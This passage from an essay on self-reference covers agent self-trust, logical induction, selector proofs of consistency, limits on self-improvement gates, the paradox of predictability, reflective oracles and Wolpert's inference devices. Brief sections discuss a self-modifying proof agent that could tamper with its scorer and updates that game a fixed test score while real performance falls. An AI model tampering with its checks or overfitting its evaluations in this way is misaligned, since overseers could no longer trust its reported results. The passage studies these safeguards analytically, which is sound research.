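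This small gap prevents a contradiction. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence G that is true exactly when P(⌜G⌝) < 1. If P(G) were less than 1, the agent would be certain of that and therefore certain of G, which would make P(G) equal to 1. So P(G) must be 1. The agent is then certain that P(⌜G⌝) < 1, which is false. It is also certain that P(⌜G⌝) is greater than 0.9, 0.99, and so on. These beliefs are consistent if the agent's mathematics allows P(⌜G⌝) to be infinitesimally below 1.

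Christiano and his co-authors proved that probabilities obeying the principle exist. However, the agent is then certain that P(⌜G⌝) falls short of 1 by at least 1/n for some whole number n, while also being certain, for each particular n, that it does not. No program can calculate the probabilities, even roughly, because such a program could separate all the sentences provable in arithmetic from all those refutable in it, which is known to be impossible.

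The principle also concerns what the agent's probabilities are, not whether they are accurate. A program can fully satisfy it while assigning a 99% probability to a wrong tax rate. To trust a later version of itself, an agent needs some reason to think that version's confidence will track the truth.

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, provides a condition of this kind. Their algorithm assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them every day as it calculates. It works like a market in which the price of a bet on a sentence is the sentence's probability. The algorithm sets prices so that no trader using an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Demski and colleagues describe the aim as having beliefs that are hard, rather than impossible, to exploit with bets.

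Write P_n for the probabilities on day n, E_n for expected values on that day, and f(n) for some later day. The *self-trust* property states that

E_n[1(φ_n) · Ind(P_{f(n)}(φ_n) > p)] ≳ p · E_n[Ind(P_{f(n)}(φ_n) > p)].

Here φ_n is the sentence under consideration on day n, and 1(φ_n) is 1 if that sentence is true and 0 if it is false. Ind is 1 if the later probability is clearly above p and 0 if it is at or below p, with a smooth rise in between. The sign ≳ means that the left side may fall short of the right side only by an amount that shrinks to zero as n grows.

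If the program assumes that it will give a sentence a probability above 90% after more calculation, then under that assumption it should now give the sentence a probability of about 90% or higher. It can rely on its later judgment in this way without knowing what that judgment will be.

Sentences like "the probability of this sentence on day f(n) will be below 90%" make the smooth rise necessary. If the later probability were above 90%, the sentence would be false, so trusting that probability would be a mistake. With a sharp cut-off, such sentences could break the rule. But their probabilities settle very close to 90%, and Ind gives hardly any weight to a later probability just above the cut-off.

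The guarantee has a serious weakness: it describes what happens as n grows without limit, but doesn't give a date by which the shortfall will be less than, say, 1%. The algorithm is computable but far too slow to use, and Demski and colleagues note that its early beliefs can be almost anything. An agent that has to decide today whether to install its successor therefore cannot rely on the guarantee.

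Their own results, from 2025, concern trust in decisions rather than beliefs. One agent trusts another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other. They study agents that use *updateless decision theory*, which chooses the action the agent would have wanted to commit to in advance. If such an agent chooses its entire plan at once, and only its outward behaviour affects how well it does, it never strictly prefers to modify itself. Any plan that includes a self-modification has an equally good counterpart in which the agent behaves the same way without modifying itself.

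Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because an agent that makes one decision in advance never has to trust a later decision. They prove a similar result for an agent that chooses each action separately, but under strong assumptions. A self-modification can change the agent's response to only one observation, and the agent must expect its later choice to be as good as the best available action before knowing which action that is. They compare this expectation to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They call the results mathematical sketches. An agent that would not choose to modify itself may still reason badly.

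### Artemov's argument that arithmetic proves its own consistency

The logician Sergei Artemov thinks logicians have misread the restriction on self-proof. In *The Provability of Consistency* (2019), he argues that Con(PA), the usual arithmetical sentence for "Peano arithmetic is consistent", distorts what consistency originally meant. In *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024), he attributes a different idea to the mathematician David Hilbert, in which consistency is an endless series of statements, one for each derivation D, that D contains no contradiction.

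To prove the whole series, Artemov uses a *selector proof*, which consists of a procedure that turns any derivation D into a proof that D contains no contradiction, and a single proof that the procedure always works. He gives a selector proof of the consistency of Peano arithmetic and shows that Peano arithmetic can formalise it. This doesn't contradict Gödel's theorem, because the proof never derives Con(PA).

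*Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Grobner, 2026) extends the method to other systems, including the set theory ZF, and explains how the procedure works. Any derivation uses only finitely many axioms. The procedure collects them, uses the system's own proof that they are consistent, and concludes that the derivation does not end in 0 = 1. A longer derivation may need more axioms, so the procedure never produces one proof that covers every derivation.

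*Non-Compact Proofs* (2025) states precisely which proofs of arithmetic's consistency Gödel's theorem rules out. A proof of a series of statements is *compact* if some finite part of arithmetic is enough to prove them all. If the series expressing consistency had a compact proof, arithmetic would also prove the single general sentence that asserts consistency. Gödel showed that it can't, so his theorem excludes compact proofs of consistency but not others.

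Artemov has identified a real difference between proving every member of a series and proving the general sentence. But the selector proof gives little reassurance to anyone who doubts that arithmetic is consistent. Suppose arithmetic has a selector proof that some system S is consistent, but a derivation in S ends in 0 = 1. Checking the derivation would give an arithmetical proof that it ends in 0 = 1, and the selector would give an arithmetical proof that it does not. Arithmetic would then be inconsistent. The selector proof therefore shows that S is consistent if arithmetic is, which is trivial when S is arithmetic itself.

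Gadsby's *Properties of Selector Proofs* (2025) recommends using selector proofs to show that one system is consistent if another is. It also shows that arithmetic has selector proofs of consistency for infinitely many true systems stronger than itself.

Weaver clarified the problem in 2013 with an argument that applies to any system containing arithmetic, even an inconsistent one. If a derivation in the system does not end in 0 = 1, the system can prove this by checking the derivation. If it does end in 0 = 1, the system is inconsistent and proves everything, including that the derivation does not end in 0 = 1. Either way, the system has a proof that the derivation does not end in 0 = 1, and it can prove that it has such a proof for every derivation. An inconsistent system can therefore establish the whole series of these statements about itself.

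Artemov's procedure relies on the consistency of finite collections of axioms rather than on the fact that a contradiction implies everything. Someone who already accepts arithmetic learns more from it about why no contradiction appears. But an inconsistent arithmetic would also prove that Artemov's procedure works.

*Provability of Consistency* states that allowing selector proofs adds no theorems to Peano arithmetic, so an agent deciding whether to approve a successor gains nothing new to act on. The agent also needs its successor's conclusions to be true, which consistency does not guarantee. For example, if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it remains consistent when the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" is added.

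### What a proof of one's own soundness would be worth

Suppose the invoice program announced a proof that T is consistent, using only the axioms of T. By Gödel's second theorem, T cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. An inconsistent system, however, proves every sentence, including the sentence that it is consistent. A correct proof would therefore show that T is inconsistent, whereas a fuel gauge's agreement with itself is no evidence either way.

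Weaker forms of self-approval can avoid Löb's theorem, but they are not evidence of soundness. Weaver extends arithmetic with the notion of an *assertible* sentence, one that has a perfect rational justification. The resulting system proves that all its theorems are assertible. It avoids Löb's theorem because it does not let an agent infer that a sentence is true from the fact that it is assertible, and it restricts the rule that every sentence is either true or false.

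If the arithmetical axioms are true, the system never proves a false arithmetical sentence or proves that one is assertible. An engineer who trusts the axioms can therefore let a machine act on assertible sentences, which solves the problem of the assistant. But the system's proof that its theorems are assertible doesn't depend on the axioms being true. The system could give the same proof if one of them were false, so the useful guarantee comes from the engineer's reasons for believing the axioms.

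### Checking from outside

An outside verifier can check an agent's proofs one at a time without deciding whether the agent is generally reliable. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes an agent that rewrites its own code and searches for proofs in Lean, a computer language for writing and checking mathematical proofs. The agent can change code close to the part that scores it, so its own claims of success do not count. Instead, a fixed program that the agent cannot change checks each proof against the original problem. This program rejects proofs that use Lean's commands for skipping a step and prevents the agent from substituting an easier theorem.

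This check works equally well whether the agent is sound, unsound or dishonest. But someone must run it on every proof, so no one can use it to approve in advance everything a successor will do. A correct proof of a badly worded statement will also pass.

To prove that the agent's whole system is sound, a verifier needs axioms that the agent lacks. A separate computer that uses T is no more able than the agent to prove that T is consistent. A verifier that uses T₁ can easily prove it, but T₁ contains all the axioms of T₀, so anyone who doubts T₀ has at least as much reason to doubt T₁.

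The most useful verifier uses different axioms from the system it checks, rather than the same axioms plus more. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved that Peano arithmetic is consistent by combining a much weaker form of arithmetic with one strong principle about a particular infinite ordinal. His system doesn't contain all of Peano arithmetic, and Peano arithmetic cannot prove his principle. Someone who finds the principle convincing in itself therefore has a reason to trust Peano arithmetic without already assuming all of it, though they still have to trust something they have not proved.

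An outside verifier can fail in another way if the agent can anticipate its decisions. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that no gate for accepting or rejecting proposed updates to an agent can always finish, accept every real improvement and reject everything else. The proof uses the same reversal as the halting problem, with a proposed update that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it.

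Moser and colleagues acknowledge that, for a gate that judges one update at a time, this is close to Rice's theorem. They go further by showing that it doesn't help to require only that a searcher find one improvement in a list of proposals whenever the list contains one, even if the searcher can read the code that generates the list. Letting the gate toss coins doesn't help either, provided it always finishes and is wrong at most a third of the time, because a slower program could try every possible sequence of tosses and give the more likely answer. That program would be a gate that was never wrong.

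A gate can still reject every bad update if it is allowed to reject some good ones too, as the cautious filter for harmful programs does. The Gödel machine works this way if its axioms are true. A gate can also judge each update by its performance within a fixed time and consider only a fixed number of proposals. It can then test them all and will find an improvement in this limited score if one exists.

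But Moser and colleagues also construct a series of updates in which the limited score rises at every step while the true performance falls. The same could happen to an invoice program if the firm always tested it on the same thousand invoices. Each version might handle one more test invoice correctly but start to mishandle several kinds of invoice that aren't in the test. The gate's result would be correct for the test score every time, but after twenty updates the program would be worse at processing invoices overall.

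## Whether an agent can know what it is about to do

An agent that never makes a mistake in reasoning may still be unable to correctly predict its own next action. This is easiest to see in a deterministic world, where the state of everything at one time and the laws of nature fix all that happens later. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces in such a world and the position of everything in it, and so could calculate the entire future.

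Suppose we give that intelligence a box with a red light and a green light. The intelligence has to press a red or a green button at 11:59 to predict which light will come on at noon. A simple circuit detects the button and turns on the other light. The intelligence ought to be able to predict the box, because the world is deterministic, but whichever button it presses will be wrong. Philosophers call this the *paradox of predictability*, and the box is a *counterpredictive device*, one built to do the opposite of any prediction it is shown about itself. The box needs neither free will nor randomness. Ismael (2019) points out in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* that anyone can write a deterministic program that takes in 0 or 1 and outputs the other.

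The contradiction comes from four assumptions:

- The past and the laws of nature determine which light comes on.
- A predictor inside the world can know that past and those laws, and can calculate the result.
- The predictor presses the button that matches its result.
- The box works.

Nobody doubts that such a box could work, so one of the others has to go.

### From Popper to Lewis and Richardson

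Karl Popper argued in 1950 that no machine could predict all of its own future. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, find three arguments in his work. Two of them rely on the claim that a predictor cannot fully describe itself, since it would also have to describe its own act of describing. The recursion theorem partly answers this claim, because it shows that a program can obtain its own complete text. However, that text doesn't include every physical change in the computer while the program runs.

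Popper's other argument uses Gödel's theorem. The predictor is asked today whether it will be able to say tomorrow if the information it then has is consistent. If it cannot settle the mathematical question of consistency, it cannot predict its own answer either. Rummens and Cuypers reply that an engineer could build a predictor that responds to every mathematical question with an error message, which would be easy to predict.

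According to Takács's *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Popper concluded that even the world of classical physics is not deterministic. That conclusion doesn't follow from the failure of a predictor inside the world, because the failure may itself have been determined.

In the 1960s Donald MacKay applied the idea to people. He assumed that the brain works as mechanically as a clock and that any change in what a person believes is also a change in their brain. When someone learns a prediction about their own choice, their brain is therefore no longer in the state the prediction was based on. MacKay concluded that the choice is "logically indeterminate" until the person makes it.

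But a change in the brain need not change the choice. In an example from Rummens and Cuypers, someone predicts that I will help my neighbour fix a shed tomorrow. If I hear this and see no reason not to help, I will still help. MacKay counted a prediction as true only if it would stay true whether or not the person learned of it and believed it. This is a strange requirement when learning of the prediction is one of the causes of what happens.

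Takács revives MacKay's argument to claim that no physical agent can predict itself. If an agent learns the decision that follows from the facts about its brain, those facts change, so Takács says it must make a different decision. But the premises allow the changed facts to lead to the same decision, so the argument shows only that self-prediction can fail.

Michael Scriven's *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965) describes a contrarian that has the same information and powers of calculation as the predictor, so it can work out the prediction without being told it and do the opposite. Scriven inferred that the information must imply either a false prediction or none at all. Rummens and Cuypers reject this inference, because an action can follow logically from some information even if a particular predictor cannot derive it without changing the result.

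A year later, Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, objected to the premise that both sides have enough time. If the predictor and the contrarian each work by simulating the other step by step, neither can finish until it has simulated the other's whole calculation. Each would have to take longer than the other, which is impossible. There may be a predictor fast enough for any given contrarian, and vice versa, but Scriven's argument requires both to be fast enough at once.

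This is a good answer to Scriven, but it doesn't help against the box, which calculates nothing and only reacts to the button. A very fast predictor could wait until the box no longer had time to react, but the 11:59 deadline rules this out, and as Rummens and Cuypers say, it would hardly be a prediction.

### Why a predictor inside the world fails

Rummens and Cuypers locate the problem in the fact that a prediction made inside the world is itself a physical event. Let P be the predicted light and A the actual one, with 0 for red and 1 for green. If the world is deterministic, its initial state already fixes both P and A. An observer outside the world can read off A and report it. A predictor inside the world succeeds only if P = A, which is a further condition on two values that are already fixed, and nothing guarantees that they meet it. If the action depends on the prediction, so that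 A = f(P), a correct prediction has to satisfy

P = f(P).

For the box, f(P) = 1 − P, so a correct prediction would require P = 1 − P, which neither 0 nor 1 satisfies. Rummens and Cuypers conclude that determinism implies predictability only for a predictor outside the universe.

Suppose the predictor is built to press red whenever it cannot find a correct answer. It will press red and the green light will come on, and Rummens and Cuypers accept that the predictor can work this out. So it can know which light will come on, but it cannot press the matching button. On their account, the faulty assumption is that a predictor can announce whatever it can know.

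They also think that equations of the form P = f(P) will generally have no solution, but counting the possible functions suggests otherwise. With two possible actions there are four functions f, and only the one that always reverses the prediction lacks a solution. With ten possible actions, about 65% of functions have at least one. Real agents don't respond at random, but an agent has to respond in a rather special way to make every prediction false.

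Victor Gijsbers disagrees about the source of the problem. On Takács's account of his argument, even a predictor outside the world must reach its prediction by some method. If an agent inside the world can carry out the same method, it can work out the prediction and do the opposite, even if nobody reveals the prediction to it. So Gijsbers holds that the problem can arise even when the prediction is kept secret and the predictor is outside the world. He rejects the assumption that the predictor can always calculate the result, and traces the failure to Turing's proof that no program solves the halting problem.

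Rummens (2022), in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, accepts that Gijsbers has found a real example but denies that it explains all the others. Nothing about the predictor that presses red by default is undecidable, since everyone can work out what will happen. Rummens also finds Gijsbers's conditions too artificial to tell us much about people, and suggests it may be best to drop the idea of an external predictor, because nobody has said what powers it is supposed to have.

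Both are right about their own cases, because the box makes an announced prediction false, however the predictor arrived at it, while Gijsbers's agent causes a method of calculating the prediction to fail. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) gives an exact version of the second case for physical experiments. For any deterministic predictor that always finishes within a stated time, one can design an experiment that runs the predictor and produces the opposite of its forecast, as the rewritten invoice program with a deadline did.

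A different predictor with enough time to run the first one can forecast the same experiment correctly. So the proof shows that every predictor of this kind gets some experiment wrong, but it doesn't produce one experiment that every predictor gets wrong. Takács overlooks this difference in concluding that no deterministic system can ever be predicted. *Physical unknowables* makes the more careful claim that no method can answer every question about the future of a system that can run arbitrary programs with unlimited memory and time. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* adds that any universal predictor is too slow for some tasks, including predicting its own actions.

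### Whether the box tells us anything about laws of nature

Ismael has given two explanations of why the predictor fails. In her 2019 paper, she denies that it can know enough about the past. In Newton's physics, a list of where things are and how they move doesn't settle the future, because something not on the list might also exert a force. The predictor would have to know that its list was complete, and Ismael thinks nothing inside the world could know that.

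In special relativity the limit is more concrete, because nothing travels faster than light. Light from the Sun takes about eight minutes and twenty seconds to reach the Earth, so a flash on the Sun at 11:51 would reach the box at about 11:59:20. The flash could affect what happens at noon, but it would arrive too late for a predictor that had to answer at 11:59.

Dorst objects in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* that the predictor doesn't need knowledge. It might correctly guess that its list was complete. If it then calculated correctly from a true list and the true laws, its prediction ought to be correct, yet the box would still make the prediction false. Dorst also notes that Ismael's standard is very demanding. If nobody can know that a list is complete, nobody can know that there are no gold cubes heavier than 100,000 tonnes.

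Dorst prefers Ismael's earlier explanation, in *The Paradox of Predictability* (2016), that the predictor fails because it cannot know the laws. It relies on *Humeanism*, the view that the laws of nature only summarise everything that ever happens and do not make anything happen. That summary includes what the predictor says and what the box does. Dorst compares the predictor to someone who has to guess which tune a piano is playing by striking a note on the same piano, which changes the tune.

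Dorst says his explanation works only if there are no facts yet about the future, since otherwise the complete summary already exists and the predictor could guess it. That view of time seems to conflict with relativity. Dorst accepts this drawback because he thinks any explanation is better than none, just as mathematicians prefer a proof that shows why a theorem is true. Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, think no explanation is needed, because a perfect predictor whose announcement the box reverses is logically impossible, and a logical impossibility doesn't need something in nature to prevent it.

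Another explanation is simpler than Dorst's. To calculate which light will come on, the predictor has to calculate which button it will press, and that depends on the result of the calculation it is still doing. Even if it guesses the laws and the whole past correctly, no correct calculation from them can end with it pressing the matching button.

The same reply works for Dorst's case of Avi and her colleague Trey. Avi guesses the laws and the state of the world at some past time. Trey threatens to calculate what her guess implies about a box and feed the result into the box. Dorst thinks that Avi should lose confidence in her guess, because if Trey calculates correctly, the guess must be wrong. But if the guess is right, it also implies what Trey will calculate and tell the box, so he cannot calculate correctly and feed in the answer. If his prediction fails, the mistake may be in his calculation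 rather than in her guess. The paradox therefore gives little support to any particular view of what laws are.

### Sealed predictions

The box can reverse a prediction only if it receives the prediction before acting. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) imagines Alice predicting what Bob will do and sealing the prediction in an envelope that Bob opens only after he has acted. She could also send him an encrypted prediction and give him the key afterwards. Decrypting it would prove that she had known what he would do, provided she couldn't choose a key later that produced whatever answer she needed. Aaronson thinks that if Alice could do this reliably, it would probably change Bob's view of himself as much as seeing the predictions in advance.

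In terms of the equation, sealing the envelope makes A independent of P, so a correct value of P always exists. Bob might still try Scriven's strategy of working out what is in the envelope, but with only slightly more computing power than Bob, Alice can simulate him without his being able to simulate her. Aaronson therefore sets aside arguments from self-reference and asks whether Alice could physically gather enough information about Bob without destroying him. He regards this as an open scientific question for a human brain. The answer is yes for a program on an ordinary computer, because whoever runs the computer can copy the program.

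The firm could copy the invoice program, together with its memory, and give the copy tomorrow's first invoice tonight. If the original later receives the same input, including clock readings and random numbers, it will make the same decision. If the firm first shows the original what the copy decided, the original has received an input that the copy did not, so it may decide differently.

Acting on a secret prediction can also reveal it. Suppose the copy approves a forged invoice, and the firm closes the supplier's account overnight without telling the original. The original may notice the closed account and reject the invoice. Rummens makes a similar point about anyone who uses secret knowledge of the future when dealing with the person it concerns.

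An agent could try to predict its own decision by running a copy of itself, but a copy in exactly the same situation would start another copy, and so on. It also cannot easily hide its prediction from the process that makes the decision. If it were built to do the opposite of whatever it expected itself to do, it could never hold a correct expectation about its next action. Takács is right that treating the predictor and the agent as separate systems leaves out this case. But few programs are built that way. When the invoice program predicts that it will reject an invoice without a tax number, the prediction gives it no reason to do anything else.

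### Predictions that come true when announced

The firm can find out whether any announcement would be correct by running two more copies of the agent. It tells one "you will approve this invoice" and the other "you will reject it". If the first approves or the second rejects, the firm can show the original the same prediction without making it wrong. Such a prediction is a *fixed point*, because the agent still does what was predicted after being told.

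There may be more than one correct prediction of what will happen. If an influential analyst predicts that a bank's customers will withdraw their money, they may all do so, but if the analyst had predicted calm, they would have left it there. In *The Open Universe*, Ismael calls this positive interference. In negative interference, making a prediction causes it to be false. She imagines a computer that holds every known fact and has to answer the question "Is the answer that you are about to display 'no'?" It cannot answer correctly, but any other computer could, and so could the same computer a minute later. If someone asks it instead whether the answer will be "yes", either answer is correct, and the computer's knowledge of the world doesn't determine which one it should give.

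Announcing a probability gives the predictor more room. Suppose someone tells an agent that it will do something with probability p, and the agent then does it with probability

F(p) = 1 − 0.8p.

The more likely the prediction makes the act sound, the less likely the agent is to do it:

| Announced probability | Actual probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.2 |

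The announcement is correct only if p = 1 − 0.8p, which gives p = 1/1.8, or about 0.56. A predictor that didn't know the formula could start at 0.5, observe 0.6 over many trials, announce that, observe 0.52, and so on, getting closer to 0.56. This works because each error is 0.8 times the size of the one before. An agent that acted with probability 1 − p would also have a fixed point, at 0.5, but a predictor that started at 0.3 would alternate between 0.3 and 0.7 forever.

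A strict contrarian acts if the announced probability that it will act is below 0.5, and refrains otherwise. No announcement can be correct, because any figure below 0.5 makes the actual probability 1 and any other figure makes it 0. If the contrarian instead tosses a fair coin to decide when it hears exactly 0.5, then 0.5 is a correct announcement.

In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani gave a general condition under which a correct public prediction exists, and Herbert Simon applied the same idea to elections. For a single probability p, a correct prediction exists if the response F(p) is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the announcement makes only a small change in the response. Because F(p) always lies between 0 and 1, the difference F(p) − p is at least 0 when p = 0 and at most 0 when p = 1. The difference is also continuous, so it must equal 0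 for some p, and there F(p) = p. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the result to predictions of several quantities at once. The result does not apply to the strict contrarian, because its response jumps from 1 to 0.

Simon was interested in whether publishing a forecast makes voters join the winning side or support the underdog. Suppose private polling shows that a candidate would get 58% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Publishing a forecast that the candidate will win makes some supporters stay at home, and the candidate's share falls by 0.2 percentage points for every point the forecast is above 50%. If the pollster publishes 58%, the candidate gets only 56.4%, but if the pollster publishes 56.7%, the forecast is correct.

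The theorem guarantees that a correct forecast exists, but the pollster must know how voters will respond in order to find it. The guarantee can fail for small groups, because their responses cannot change smoothly. If six members of a ten-person committee vote in favour whenever the forecast is five votes or fewer, and four do so whenever it is six or more, no forecast of the vote is correct.

### Reflective oracles

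In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano used a similar fixed-point argument to describe a device that correctly answers questions about machines that can consult it. They called it a *reflective oracle*. In computing theory, an oracle is an imaginary component that answers questions no program may be able to answer. A machine M that can toss coins and consult this oracle may ask it about any such machine, including M itself. The question is whether a given machine outputs 1 with a probability above some number q. For machines that always output 0 or 1, the oracle follows this rule:

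- If the probability is above q, it answers yes.
- If the probability is below q, it answers no.
- If the probability is exactly q, it may answer either way, and may choose at random.

Now suppose M queries the oracle about whether M will output 1 with probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the probability were above one half, the oracle would answer yes and M would always output 0. If it were below one half, the oracle would answer no and M would always output 1. Both cases are contradictions, so the probability must be exactly one half, and the oracle must answer yes or no at random with equal chances.

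The contrarian no longer causes a contradiction, because the oracle may randomise its answer at the one point where a definite answer would be false. The oracle's answers also never give a machine its exact probability, only whether that probability is above or below a chosen number. The reflection principle for an agent's own probabilities avoids contradiction by leaving a similar gap.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that reflective oracles exist as mathematical objects, and used them to describe agents that base their decisions on predictions of one another's actions without an endless regress of simulations. No ordinary program can be a reflective oracle, but in 2016 Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed that a program can approach one by revising its guesses. Each guess eventually settles, though someone watching the program couldn't generally tell when. The construction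 shows that agents can have correct probabilities for their own actions without contradiction, but it doesn't provide a practical way to find those probabilities.

### Predicting a choice while making it

Some philosophers think an agent should have no such probabilities while it is deciding. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that a theory of rational decision should not assign probabilities to the options the agent is choosing between. Isaac Levi defended a similar view with the slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction. Both allow an agent to predict other people's choices and its own later ones. On their view, the invoice program may estimate how many invoices it will approve tomorrow, but not how likely it is to approve the one it is considering now.

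One argument for this view assumes that an agent's probabilities show in the bets it would accept. Someone who thinks rain is 60% likely should be willing to pay up to 60p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains. Now suppose the invoice program is offered a ticket that pays £1 if it approves the current invoice. If it doesn't much mind which way it decides, it can buy the ticket for 90p, approve the invoice and make 10p, however unlikely it thought approval was a moment earlier. The price it will pay therefore doesn't show how likely it thought approval was.

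James Joyce and Alan Hájek have both defended probabilities for one's own acts against such arguments. The betting argument shows that this kind of bet is a bad way to measure a belief, not that the belief doesn't exist. Asking people what they expect to do would avoid the problem, as long as the question didn't influence their choice. A bet too small to affect the decision might also work. If approving a forged invoice would cost the firm £10,000, a ticket that pays £1 if the program approves it gives the program no serious reason to do so. If the program then refuses to pay even 5p for the ticket, that is good evidence that it expects to reject the invoice.

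Levi's other argument starts from the claim that an agent cannot regard an action as an option while being certain that it won't take that action. Suppose an agent knows which option is best and is certain that it will choose rationally. It is then certain that it won't choose any of the others, so it would be left with only one option and nothing to decide. To keep the other options open, it must not predict its own choice.

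But being certain one won't do something is different from being unable to do it. I am certain I won't throw my laptop out of the window this afternoon, though I could easily do it. The argument also seems to rule out only certainty, since an agent that thinks it 97% likely that it will reject an invoice still regards approval as possible.

It is easier to accept the weaker claim that a prediction of one's choice is usually a bad reason for making it. If the program has rejected 97 of the last 100 invoices from a supplier, it has good evidence that it will reject the next one, but that doesn't make rejecting it correct. The program should still look at the invoice, and once it has decided, the decision is much better evidence of what it will do than its past record.

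In some decisions, however, an agent's expectations about its own choice seem relevant. In a case that Allan Gibbard and William Harper discussed in 1978, a man must spend tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo. Death has predicted which city he will choose and will be waiting there, and the man knows that Death's predictions are very reliable. If he expects to go to Aleppo, he has reason to think Death will be there, so Damascus looks safer. But once he expects to go to Damascus, Aleppo looks safer for the same reason. Like the strict contrarian, he has no stable expectation unless he can be undecided. If the cities are otherwise equally attractive and Death is equally reliable about both, he can settle at a probability of one half for each.

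On Levi and Spohn's view, the man should not assign these probabilities, which removes the instability. But he still needs some estimate of where Death is waiting, and his best evidence is what he is likely to do.

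## Limits on any predictor that is part of the world it predicts

The box with two lights makes a predictor wrong by reading its prediction and doing the opposite. David Wolpert proved that there are things a predictor inside the world cannot predict correctly, even if nothing reads its predictions. His theorem also covers observation and memory, so it bears on what an agent can know about its past, including its origin.

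### Inference devices

Wolpert named his *inference devices* in *Physical limits of inference* (2007), and his *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) gives a simpler account of them. He starts with a set U of possible worlds, each a complete history of the universe. If someone asks the invoice program a question at nine and it answers at ten, both the question and the answer are facts about that history.

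An inference device is a pair of functions on U. The setup function X gives how someone has set up the device in each world, such as what they asked it. The conclusion function Y gives the device's answer, 1 for yes or −1 for no. The device must answer yes in some worlds and no in others.

Let Γ be any quantity with at least two possible values. The device *infers* Γ if, for every possible value γ, there is a setup x such that in every world u where X(u) = x,

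Y(u) = 1 if Γ(u) = γ, and Y(u) = −1 if not.

For example, a device infers whether the sky will be clear or cloudy at noon if one setup guarantees a correct answer to "Will it be clear?" and another guarantees a correct answer to "Will it be cloudy?"

No device can infer its own answer. To do so, it would need a setup that guarantees a correct answer to "Is your answer no?" In any world with that setup, it would have to answer yes exactly when it answers no, so Y(u) = −Y(u), which neither 1 nor −1 satisfies.

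Wolpert calls proofs like this almost trivial, but this one needs very few assumptions, and none about the laws of physics, the speed of the device or the order of events. Giving the device the correct value in advance doesn't help, because only its final answer counts. Adding a second device for the questions that defeat the first, with an overseer to choose between them, doesn't help either, because the whole team is one device with its own final answer.

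Wolpert's definition also counts answers that are right by accident. Suppose a device has a different setup in every possible world. To infer a quantity Γ, it needs to be right in only one world for each value of Γ. It fails only if, for some value γ, it answers no in exactly the worlds where Γ = γ. No real machine is like this, but such a device meets the definition. The theorem therefore guarantees that a device will fail on its own answer, but it doesn't guarantee failure on anything unrelated to that answer.

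### Two devices that ask about each other

Wolpert calls two devices *distinguishable* if any setup of one can occur together with any setup of the other. He proves in his second theorem that at most one of two such devices can infer the other's answer.

Suppose the firm also has an auditing program, and it asks each program a question about the other. If there are two possible questions for each program, there are four possible worlds:

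| World | Question to the auditor | Question to the invoice program | When both are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Will the invoice program say yes? | Will the auditor say yes? | If their answers match |
| 2 | Will the invoice program say yes? | Will the auditor say no? | Never |
| 3 | Will the invoice program say no? | Will the auditor say yes? | Never |
| 4 | Will the invoice program say no? | Will the auditor say no? | If their answers differ |

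In world 2, the auditor is right only if its answer matches the invoice program's, and the invoice program is right only if the two answers differ, so one of them must be wrong.

The general proof works the same way. If the first device infers the second, it has a setup that guarantees Y₁ = Y₂. If the second infers the first, it has a setup that guarantees Y₂ = −Y₁. The devices are distinguishable, so some world has both setups, and in that world Y₁ = −Y₁, which is a contradiction.

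One of the programs can still infer the other. If the firm asks the invoice program only whether 7 is prime or whether 8 is prime, the auditor can predict its answer correctly in all four worlds. The theorem holds only if the two setups are independent. If a single switch chose both questions, so that only worlds 1 and 4 could occur, both programs could be right every time.

Neither theorem requires a device to have a description of itself or to reason well. Reinhardt's proof about machines that know their own code does require an agent that draws the relevant conclusions, as do many theories of knowledge based on possible worlds. In those theories, an agent knows something if it is true in every world its information leaves open. Even a rock on the Moon could count as knowing that it is in sunlight, because its temperature depends on whether it is.

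Wolpert proposes a stricter theory based on inference devices, in which an agent must be able to answer questions about what it knows. This requirement excludes the rock. The theory also allows an agent to know A, and to know that A implies B, without knowing B. A slow or careless agent may avoid Reinhardt's contradiction by failing to draw a conclusion, but it is still an inference device and cannot infer its own answer.

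### Breuer's theorem

*The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (Breuer, 1995) shows that an observer also cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains it. This holds in both classical and quantum physics, whether or not the laws are deterministic.

A simple version of the argument has four steps:

1. An observer can distinguish two states of a system only if the observer's own state is different in each.
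2. The observer is part of the system, so the state of the system includes the state of the observer.
3. The system has other parts too, and some of its possible states differ only in those parts.
4. The observer's state is the same in all of these, so it cannot distinguish them.

The second step uses the fact that the predictor is part of the system it predicts. An outside observer's state is separate from the system's, so it could in principle be different for every state of the system. Suppose a server has three bits of memory and the invoice program uses two of them. The server has eight possible states, and an outside instrument with three bits of its own could show which one it is in. The program has only four states, so it can't distinguish all eight. Adding a fourth bit to the server for the program to use doesn't help, because the program then has eight states and the server has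 sixteen.

The program can still find out what the third bit holds by copying it into one of its own bits, although this overwrites that bit's previous value. The theorem rules out knowing everything at once, but it does not make any particular fact unknowable. The program would need only ten bits to store which of a thousand firms built it.

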